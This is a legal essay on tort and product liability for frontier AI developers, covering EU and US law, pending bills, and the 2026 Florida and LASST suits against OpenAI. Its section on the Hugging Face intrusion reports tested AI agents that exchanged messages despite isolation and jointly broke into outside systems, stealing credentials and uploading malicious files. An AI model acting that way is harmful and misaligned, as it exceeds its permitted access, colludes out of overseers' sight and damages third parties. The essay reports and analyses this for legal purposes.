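European victims will have another route to compensation that does not require proving carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that is unsettled in American courts. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product kills or injures someone, or damages certain property or data. The directive does not cover pure economic loss, so the shops that lost a week's sales in the payment-network example would do no better than in California.

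A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Those expectations depend partly on foreseeable uses and mandatory safety rules, so the AI Act could affect whether a product is defective. A manufacturer escapes liability if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. This defence is narrow because the manufacturer would have to show that the law compelled it to build the product in the defective way, and no law compelled the developer to use weak filters.

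The directive makes proof easier through several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer may rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after an order to do so, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
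- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can benefit from a presumption that it exists.

A claimant who can prove only that the developer departed from the voluntary code cannot use the presumption about mandatory rules. The presumption for complex cases is more promising, since few technologies are harder for outsiders to analyse. But she still has to prove that a causal link is likely, which is difficult if the attacker might well have succeeded with a textbook and a rival model.

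The developer would rely on the development-risk defence, which excuses a manufacturer if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For software that the manufacturer continues to control, the relevant period extends beyond the release, and failing to issue a necessary safety update can remove the defence. Member states may also exclude the defence in some circumstances.

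Courts interpreting the older 1985 directive, which contained a similar defence, have held defendants liable for known dangers that they could not detect in a particular product. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood was infected but had no test to identify it. The High Court in London held the suppliers liable, reasoning that the defence covers only unknown dangers and that a supplier that knows about a danger and goes ahead takes the risk of liability. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar decision in 1995 about a refillable water bottle that exploded because of a crack too fine to detect.

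In *Roe v Minister of Health*, Dr Graham escaped liability in negligence for invisible cracks because he had no reason to know about them. Under product liability, by contrast, a company that knows such cracks occur is liable even if no inspection could find the one that caused the injury. A developer that released a model after announcing that it could not rule out a dangerous capability resembles the blood authority more than Dr Graham. The developer could answer that the suppliers knew for certain that some bags were infected, whereas nobody knew whether its model had the capability at all. No court has decided whether that difference matters.

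The developer might also argue that its model supplied only information, which the directive's recitals exclude from the definition of a product. This resembles the dispute in *Garcia* over whether the harm came from an app's design or from the ideas in its output. If the victim's claim still succeeds, the attacker's guilt would not reduce what the developer owes.

The directive does not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 remains in force.

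The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive as a companion law for claims based on fault. The draft defined a duty of care as a standard of conduct, set by national or EU law, that protects interests such as life and property. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached such a duty, courts would in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so European negligence claims still depend on each country's rules.

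### When federal law displaces tort claims

In the United States, the strongest compliance defence is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. If a federal statute preempts a negligence claim, the claim fails however careless the defendant was. No federal statute currently governs the release of frontier models, so a developer sued today could not use this defence. Three Supreme Court decisions indicate when a developer might be able to use it.

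In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda claimed that the company was negligent not to fit an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between several safety devices to allow a gradual introduction. The court held, by five votes to four, that a state rule requiring airbags would obstruct this plan. The claim failed even though the federal statute preserved common-law liability for companies that complied.

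*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a heart catheter that burst inside a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a detailed safety review, which took about 1,200 hours for an average application. The statute barred states from imposing any "requirement" that differed from the federal ones. Eight justices agreed that tort law's duties of care are requirements, so federal law preempted the claim.

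The result was different in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected a nausea drug in a dangerous way. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. The court treated the federal label as a minimum and upheld her award against the manufacturer by six votes to three.

A federal AI law could resemble any of these. If officials had to approve each model and Congress barred additional state requirements, a developer with an approval would rely on *Riegel*. If officials had knowingly left developers to choose between safeguards, the developer would rely on *Geier*, and a clause preserving tort claims might not save the victims' claims. If the law set a minimum that developers could exceed, the victims would rely on *Wyeth*.

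Federal regulation of a dangerous technology does not automatically preempt state tort claims. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the estate of a worker contaminated with plutonium won punitive damages under state law. The company argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. The Supreme Court agreed that states could not regulate it directly, but held that Congress had meant injured people to keep their tort remedies.

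### Shields in state bills

States can also decide whether compliance is a defence, because tort law is mainly state law. The early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General authorise private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given the developer a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. Legislators amended the bill before Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026, so a developer can rely on that defence only if it is in the enacted text. If a certification law does not address civil claims, the ordinary rule applies and a certificate is evidence of care.

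Illinois considered a broader shield in SB 3444. As introduced, the bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability for critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied if the developer had published its safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

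Under the shield, a careless developer would have been liable if an attack with its model injured 99 people, but not if it injured 100. The shield would also have turned a disclosure duty into a standard of conduct, since publishing the right documents would have excused negligence without anyone judging whether the safeguards they described were adequate. In the hypothetical, the victims would have had to prove recklessness. They might have done so by showing that the developer knew about stronger safeguards and consciously accepted the danger of mass death, but this is much harder than proving that it acted unreasonably. Illinois's disclosure statute, SB 315, by contrast, preserves other legal duties.

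### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. According to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and are preparing new bills for January. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse then, so the following proposals matter mainly as models for later bills.

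The narrowest proposal is Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025. It would protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use AI to serve clients. In exchange, developers would have to publish information about how the model works. NBC News reported that the protection would not extend to recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill would not affect the pathogen victims' claims, because an anonymous attacker is not a professional serving a client.

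The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would come closest to a federal conduct standard. Its sponsors include the Republican Jay Obernolte, who introduced it, and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Licensed private verifiers would assess developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. They would check for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with cyber weapons, so it could cover a human-directed attack on a payment network, which the state disclosure statutes leave out.

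This standard is weaker than negligence in one respect, because it compares all of a model's benefits with all of its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass even if its developer had carelessly skipped a cheap precaution, as it could under the broad reading of SB 1047's ban.

Negligence claims would probably survive the FRONTIER Act. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill would preempt state laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers about risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The ordinary duty of care is not new and does not concern reporting. The June discussion draft from which the bill grew protected negligence claims more clearly. As Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, it would have preempted only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, while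 preserving laws of general applicability and state authority over deployment. Both provisions would cover a negligence claim over a model's release, because negligence is a law of general applicability and releasing a model is deployment.

That draft's critics were more concerned about state statutes. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft turned "the current floor" for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Losing those laws could still weaken negligence suits somewhat, because victims would need equivalent federal disclosures to replace the evidence they now get under state law.

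A developer could also cite *Geier* and argue that holding it liable would undermine a licensed verifier's judgment. The victims would answer that a private verifier that finds a model acceptable has not decided that further precautions are undesirable. They would have little chance of suing the verifier itself because, according to PolicyRisk, verifiers would be immune from most suits over harms they assess, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

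The other proposals are less developed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text. If Congress left enforcement of a federal "duty of care" entirely to officials and included a broad preemption clause, victims could lose a duty they can enforce under state law without gaining the right to enforce the federal one.

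Anthropic pitched a draft AI safety bill to US lawmakers in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft would override certain state laws, including some of California's. Whether it would also override tort claims depends on the wording. If Congress preserved those claims, an official's failure to seek a suspension would be a poor defence, because a danger can be unreasonable without being imminent. Failing to block a model also falls far short of the detailed approval in *Riegel*.

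On 7 October, meanwhile, Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them, addressing what Ramakrishnan calls the remedial black-hole problem. The draft may do less for the pathogen victims, since a person planned that attack and the model only provided advice.

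| Proposal | Stage | Would state negligence claims survive? |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Introduced in 2025 | Yes, except for some claims about professional services |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Probably |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Unknown; it would override state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Pitched to lawmakers in October 2026 | Unclear; it would override certain state laws |
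| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Probably; its purpose is to make suits easier |

Two other proposals would add federal liability. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create federal product claims against developers and displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft would let people sue developers in negligence and strict liability and allow states to offer greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

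### The case for a safe harbour

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes the most developed argument for protecting developers that meet an approved standard. Ball proposes that government authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and check whether developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return victims could not sue them in tort over their customers' misuse of their models. Developers could still be liable for other harms. If a model escaped during testing and began defrauding people, for example, Ball thinks its developer should probably be liable.

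His main objection to negligence is that judges and juries without expertise would write the first real safety standards for AI, in whatever order cases reached them. One bad ruling could disrupt the whole industry. He also doubts that foreseeability can limit liability for a technology as general as intelligence, because almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable. He compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies, which are generally not liable for crimes that customers commit using their services.

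Ball adds that tort law is a wasteful way to compensate people. By the estimates he cites, victims receive roughly half of the money awarded in tort litigation, and much of the rest goes to lawyers and administrative costs. The federal scheme for people injured by vaccines, which does not require proof of fault, delivers about 85 per cent to victims.

The argument about expertise is serious. The earlier calculations in the hypothetical depended on probabilities, and honest experts' estimates of these could differ by a factor of a thousand. A jury is badly placed to choose between such estimates after a catastrophe. A specialist body could examine the model before release and order more testing if needed. The developer would also know beforehand what it had to do.

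### The case against

The comparison with telephone companies is weaker. A telephone company does not understand its customers' calls or help them with failed laboratory procedures. A developer that hosts its own model can train it to refuse such help, filter its answers and close suspicious accounts. The pathogen victims claim that those safeguards were inadequate, so their case is more like a claim over a badly maintained power line than one over a customer's misuse of electricity.

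A certificate is also only as reliable as the tests behind it. When a risk is not ruled out, the certifier faces the same uncertainty as the developer. It might demand a wider safety margin, but it cannot know that the model is safe, and its judgment could soon be out of date if researchers found a new way to draw out the model's abilities. Tort law lets a court consider what the developer learned after certification. If immunity continued after new evidence appeared, the developer would have one less reason to act on that evidence.

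Competition between certifiers is another problem because developers might choose the least demanding one. Ball recognises this danger and includes safeguards against it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors addressed a similar danger by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. Neither approach would compensate people injured before anyone noticed that the certifier had been lax.

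Ball's comparison with the vaccine scheme is weakest on compensation. That scheme delivers more money to victims because Congress created a fund as well as restricting lawsuits. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, treats immunity in return for audits and transparency as a separate policy from no-fault compensation. A state could adopt the immunity without the fund, leaving the families in the hypothetical to bear the whole loss.

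Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers on the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it and helps victims receive compensation quickly. As they point out, the cap does not reduce the harm an accident could do. Victims of a large enough disaster would go partly uncompensated unless Congress voted more money.

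Michigan tried a safe harbour without a fund. From 1996, its law protected drug manufacturers from most product liability suits if the FDA had approved the drug, with exceptions such as fraud on the agency. The legislature repealed the protection in 2023 after years of complaints that injured residents had no remedy. FDA approval at least involved a review of each drug's safety and effectiveness, which is far more scrutiny than any disclosure statute requires of an AI developer.

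Some opponents of safe harbours want to expand liability. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability on frontier developers, void contracts that make others indemnify them, and leave negligence claims in place. Under that bill, compliance would not be a defence to strict liability.

The best argument for a safe harbour therefore supports only a demanding one. It would require an independent expert to judge the particular release, end when serious new evidence appeared, and come with a fund or compulsory insurance. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would provide much of the same certainty while disadvantaging victims less. Protection that developers gain by publishing documents, as in SB 3444, has little to recommend it, because nobody has to decide that the model is safe enough to release.

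### A fully compliant developer

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical obeyed SB 53, signed the EU code and followed the NIST framework, but still skipped the four weeks of testing and the stronger safeguards.

In an American court today, the victims' claim would go to the jury despite the developer's compliance. The judge would let jurors hear about the compliance but instruct them that it does not settle whether the developer was negligent. The developer's lawyers would argue that the company looked for the danger, told the truth about what it found and followed recognised procedures. That would make punitive damages less likely and might persuade some jurors that there was no breach. The victims' lawyers would ask at what point in those procedures the developer had considered the stronger filters and rejected them.

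The EU code might then weaken the defence. As a signatory, the developer had to determine before release that the systemic risks were acceptable, leaving a margin for uncertainty. But its transparency report admitted that it could not rule out substantial help to a novice. The developer could reconcile the two documents by saying that its filters made the remaining risk acceptable, but it would have to show that it had good evidence of how well the filters worked. If it had none, the victims could use its own compliance file to argue that it had approved the release without a basis.

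The developer's position would be much stronger if it had a record showing that independent testers had attacked the filters for weeks and that the rejected safeguards had performed no better. That record would be good evidence of reasonable care in any court, whether or not a statute or code had required the developer to keep it.

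## The 2026 suits by Florida and LASST against OpenAI

The victims in the hypothetical cannot claim damages until the attack has made someone ill. In 2026, two plaintiffs asked courts to restrain OpenAI before any catastrophe occurred. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants a judge to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, wants an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. Only Florida pleads negligence, and that claim is about people ChatGPT has allegedly already harmed.

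### Florida's complaint

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts. Four allege violations of the state's consumer protection statute, the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

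In the negligence count, the state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT unsafely, tested it inadequately and failed to warn of its risks, and that this led to psychological harm, violence and death in Florida, including the Florida State University shooting. The state repeats the allegation in *Raine* that OpenAI cut months of safety work on GPT-4o to one week. It adds that the company's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks before a release, later admitted that the process was "squeezed".

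That admission resembles the skipped testing in the hypothetical, but it may not help Florida much. Rushing tests for biological weapons risks would not make OpenAI liable for a suicide, because of the limit on scope of liability. Florida would have to show that OpenAI also rushed the tests that could have revealed how ChatGPT responds to suicidal or violent users.

It is also unclear whose losses the state could recover. The state claims damages suffered by "the State of Florida and its citizens", but injured people normally sue for themselves, as victims of the university shooting have done. The state's own losses would mostly be spending on public services such as policing and medical care, and courts disagree about whether a government can recover such spending from a careless company.

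The consumer protection counts avoid some of these problems. The attorney general can seek an injunction against a company that is likely to break the statute, without waiting for an injury. He can also seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" covers a company that should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. But the statute excludes claims for personal injury or death. OpenAI could argue that much of the complaint is in substance such a claim, and Florida would answer that it is seeking penalties and court orders rather than compensation for deaths.

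In its design-defect count, Florida alleges that the defendants knew ChatGPT could cause harm up to and including human extinction, released it anyway, and thereby created dangers that outweigh its benefits. In this weighing, as in the Hand formula, a large enough imagined catastrophe outweighs any benefit, so Florida needs evidence that ChatGPT itself creates such a risk.

### Insiders' warnings as admissions

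Florida tries to supply that evidence from the defendants' own words. It quotes Altman saying in a 2015 interview that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also quotes him citing an AI that could design new pathogens and one that could hack into computer systems as reasons to be nervous. According to the state, Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, emailed the board that the company was putting products and revenue first and safety third.

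The rule that makes a company's own statements admissible against it also covers what its employees say about their work while they are employed there. Altman is a defendant, so Florida can use his remarks against him. But he gave his 2015 interview in June, before OpenAI was founded in December, so he was not speaking as an officer of the company. Leike's email probably qualifies if he sent it before he left, but his later public criticism probably doesn't.

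Florida added newer warnings in September. It quoted Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, who saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*. He did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The foundation is one of the defendants, so Florida can argue that a director's statement is an admission against it. OpenAI would say he was giving a personal opinion.

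Florida also quoted Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, who accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said this when he resigned from Anthropic, so it is not an admission by OpenAI. The state would probably need to call him as a witness.

Even if a judge admits all these statements, most are about what future AI might do. They don't prove that OpenAI knew a particular model was dangerous when releasing it, as a company's risk rating for that model might. The most useful document in the complaint for the negligence count is the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes if a user gave it an unsafe prompt. That statement is about an existing model and the kind of harm that Florida alleges.

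### The motion to halt development

OpenAI first tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that Florida's claims depended on a federal law on children's online privacy, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law. The federal court sent the case back in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), holding that it lacked jurisdiction and that "complete preemption" did not apply. That doctrine affects only which court hears a case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that the federal privacy law displaces the claims about children's data.

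On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that would last until the case is decided. He asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. His other five requests concern ChatGPT's users and include keeping it from minors in Florida and forbidding OpenAI to misrepresent its safety.

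A plaintiff seeking a temporary injunction in Florida must normally show a substantial likelihood of winning the case, irreparable harm without the order, no adequate remedy in damages, and a benefit to the public interest. Florida courts have sometimes presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to enforce the law. That presumption would help Uthmeier stop a deceptive advertisement, but it would help him less in getting the ban on development, because he must first identify a law that OpenAI breaks by developing a model.

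He may also have to show that the catastrophe is likely. The US Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that a mere possibility of irreparable harm does not justify a preliminary injunction. The decision governs federal courts, but Florida's test is similar. A negligence plaintiff can argue that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death is worth guarding against, but that argument is harder to make under a test that requires likely harm.

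*Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975) offers Florida a better precedent. A company was dumping iron-ore waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. Scientists could neither establish nor rule out that swallowing the fibres would make people ill. The federal appeals court refused to shut the plant immediately, but held that the potential danger justified ordering the company to end the discharges within a reasonable time. However, the court relied partly on a federal statute against pollution that endangered health, and no equivalent statute covers AI models.

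Without such a statute, Florida's best basis for acting early may be public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as health or safety. Courts can order a defendant to end a nuisance before it has injured everyone it threatens. But the statute that lets the attorney general sue over nuisances mainly covers buildings and other places, so he would probably have to rely on the common law in a case about software.

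Uthmeier would then face *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), in which Miami-Dade County sued gun manufacturers for negligence and public nuisance and asked the court to order changes in how they designed guns. A Florida appeals court upheld the dismissal. It said that the county was trying to regulate firearms through the courts, and that manufacturers do not control what criminals do with guns after a sale. Uthmeier can distinguish his case on the second point, since OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it at any time. The first point is harder to answer, because a rule that nobody may develop a model without a third party's approval looks like a licensing system, which legislatures usually create.

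OpenAI also develops its models mainly in California, so it could argue that a Florida judge should not control lawful work in another state. The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) describes the consequence of non-compliance differently, as a ban on releasing new models in Florida. An order limited to Florida would be easier to defend but would do little to protect the state from a pathogen, which could arrive from anywhere.

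Uthmeier may also need to amend the June complaint. It predates the Hugging Face intrusion on which the motion relies, and it did not specifically ask the court to halt development. Temporary injunctions usually protect the relief that a plaintiff seeks at trial.

### OpenAI's answer to Florida

Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has in effect agreed to the order. AI leaders, including Altman, had called for slower development, and the state wrote in its motion, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The state also claimed that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" such an injunction (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*).

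This is good rhetoric but a poor legal argument, because a company can support rules for all developers without consenting to an order that binds only itself and leaves its rivals free to continue. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, similarly told the press that the company wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

Pusateri also said that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion and would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI could use the pause to argue that there is no emergency. Florida would answer that OpenAI could end a voluntary pause at any time, and courts are often reluctant to accept a promise to stop in place of an order. The pause may also help a later negligence plaintiff, because it is evidence that waiting is feasible for a leading developer. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI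 should have waited before it knew about the incidents that led to the pause.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Florida's motion cites several of those incidents, and LASST's suit is mainly about the largest, an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

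LASST alleges that the agents stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and reached parts of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's services, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST also says that OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk cyber activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*, reports that the complaint lists other intrusions, including an attack in May on RubyGems, a service for programmers, and others on Australian government websites.

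The RubyGems attack could help show that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, because it happened two months earlier. But it only came to light after July, so LASST would have to show that OpenAI already knew about it or should have noticed. OpenAI would have a poor excuse for not noticing if it tested hundreds of agents for hacking skill without monitoring where they went.

### Why LASST did not plead negligence

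LASST filed its suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. It had little basis for suing in negligence, because the agents did not injure its staff or damage its property. It says only that it lost time and money because of the attack, and under *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* a company generally owes strangers no duty to protect them from purely financial losses.

LASST's suit relies instead on two California statutes. The Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so. Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under it, and Hugging Face has not joined the case. LASST therefore also uses the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks another law if the plaintiff lost money or property because of it. LASST also argues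 that it is unfair for OpenAI to make others bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

LASST does not have to prove under this route that OpenAI fell below the standard of reasonable care, but its computer-access claim requires proof that the access was knowing, which is more demanding. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports two versions of the allegation. The first is that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems. The second is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness".

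The law has not settled whether software can know something in the legal sense, or whether a company knows whatever its AI agents know. AB 316 stops OpenAI from pleading that its AI acted autonomously, but LASST must still prove knowledge. Arguing that OpenAI's employees knew is more conventional. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning it. If a California court used that definition, LASST would need evidence that staff thought the agents would probably break into outside systems and deliberately avoided finding out. Evidence that OpenAI had failed to rule out an escape would not be enough. LASST's best allegation may be that OpenAI removed the agents' cyber safeguards and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended.

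### Whether LASST can sue at all

Before 2004, anyone could sue on behalf of the public under California's Unfair Competition Law. Voters then limited private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. LASST says it meets this requirement because it had to divert staff and money to respond to the hack.

The leading case is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). A doctors' association had spent staff time advising members about an insurer's policy on referring patients to doctors outside its network. The California Supreme Court held that such staff time could count as lost money or property if the organisation was responding to a threat to its existing mission. Money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it does not count.

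That condition is awkward for a legal group. If LASST's lawyers spent August analysing the intrusion, OpenAI will say that they were preparing to sue. LASST would have a stronger case if it had spent the time securing its own systems or advising other organisations. It would also have to show that the intrusion threatened its mission, and OpenAI might reply that a group founded to campaign for safer technology was doing its usual work.

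If LASST has standing, it must still persuade the judge that another intrusion is likely, because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm. The later incidents help its case. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face incident was serious, that it had taken "a series of actions in response", and that the suit was "completely without merit".

The wording of the injunction is another problem, because LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, which is already illegal. An order would add the threat of punishment for contempt, but judges dislike orders that merely repeat a statute. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that he hopes an injunction would make developers change how they build their systems. An order to keep safety classifiers on during hacking tests, or to cut the agents off from the internet, would do that more directly.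 OpenAI might object that classifiers would prevent the tests from measuring what the agents can do.

### The two suits compared

| | Florida | LASST |
|---|---|---|
| Injury claimed | Deaths, violence, psychological harm and costs to the state | Staff time and money spent responding to the intrusion |
| OpenAI's conduct | Mainly designing, testing and marketing ChatGPT | Testing agents without cyber safeguards |
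| State of mind to prove | For negligence, what OpenAI should have known | For the computer-access claim, actual knowledge or wilful blindness |
| Remedy | Injunctions, damages and civil penalties | Injunction only |
| Main difficulty | Connecting past chatbot harms to a ban on new models | Standing |

Florida's suit involves the more serious injuries, but the order it asks for has little to do with most of them. If OpenAI stopped developing new models, the existing ChatGPT could still encourage a suicidal teenager. LASST's request fits the incident it describes much better, but its own injury is small.

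### What a ruling would mean for negligence

A temporary injunction for Florida would not establish that OpenAI was negligent, because the judge would only be predicting that the state would probably win at least one of its claims, possibly a consumer protection claim that does not require proof of carelessness. A refusal would not clear OpenAI either, since the judge might think its conduct was careless but a ban on development would be excessive.

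A decision on whether the negligence count can go to trial would matter more. If the judge held that OpenAI owed no duty to people harmed by ChatGPT's users, developers everywhere would cite the ruling, although a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. If the claim went to trial and a jury found that one week of testing was too little, victims in the hypothetical could point to the verdict as a useful example. It would not settle their own case, because it would concern a different model and different dangers.

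Other victims of ChatGPT might not be able to rely on a verdict in Florida's suit either. In *Stogniew v. McQueen* (1995), the Florida Supreme Court kept the rule that a finding in one lawsuit is binding in another only if both involve the same parties. California abandoned that rule in 1942, so later plaintiffs there could more easily rely on a finding against OpenAI in LASST's suit.

A win for LASST would establish that OpenAI broke a computer-access law or competed unfairly while testing its agents. It would not decide when a developer may release a model. But if the court found that OpenAI's managers knew their agents would probably break into outside systems, Hugging Face could use that finding to argue that OpenAI had foreseen the danger. If LASST failed to prove knowledge, OpenAI might still have been negligent, because a reasonable developer could have recognised a danger that OpenAI's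 managers overlooked. If LASST lost for lack of standing, the court would not have ruled on OpenAI's conduct.

As of the latest reports, neither court had decided whether to restrain a developer over a catastrophe that nobody has shown to be likely, whether an AI agent's intrusion can count as its developer's knowing act, or whether LASST can sue over the intrusion. A Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times carried in October mentioned Florida's motion but no ruling on it. OpenAI's only reported responses to the motion and to LASST's complaint were its statements to the press.

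## Whether the threat of damages makes developers careful enough

If courts refuse to restrain developers before a catastrophe, the threat of paying damages afterwards is a developer's main legal reason to be careful. This threat works well when a careless company can expect to pay for most of the harm it causes. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI is different because most of the expected harm would come from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

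### Losses too large to pay

In the hypothetical release, the extra testing and stronger safeguards cost $200 million and the attack causes a loss of $100 billion, so the precautions are worth taking if they cut the probability of the attack by at least 1 in 500. But suppose the developer would run out of money after paying $30 billion. If it counts only what it might have to pay, it breaks even at

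$200 million ÷ $30 billion = 1 in 150

Lowering the probability of an attack by 1 in 300 would prevent expected harm worth about $333 million but save the developer only $100 million in expected damages, so it would not spend the $200 million. It has even less reason to spend the money if the victims might lose in court. If they had an even chance of proving their case, the developer's expected payment after an attack would fall to $15 billion, and the spending would have to lower the probability of an attack by at least 1 in 75 to be worthwhile for the developer.

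This calculation assumes that the precautions save the developer money only by making an attack less likely. Under negligence law, they can also save it money if an attack happens anyway, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose the precautions would lower the chance of an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 125, a reduction of 1 in 500. Under strict liability, the developer would save an expected $60 million and would not buy them. Under negligence, if the court judged accurately, it would avoid its entire expected payment of $300 million and would buy them. But if the chance of an attack without the precautions were below 1 in 150, even escaping liability altogether would save the developer less than the $200 million they cost.

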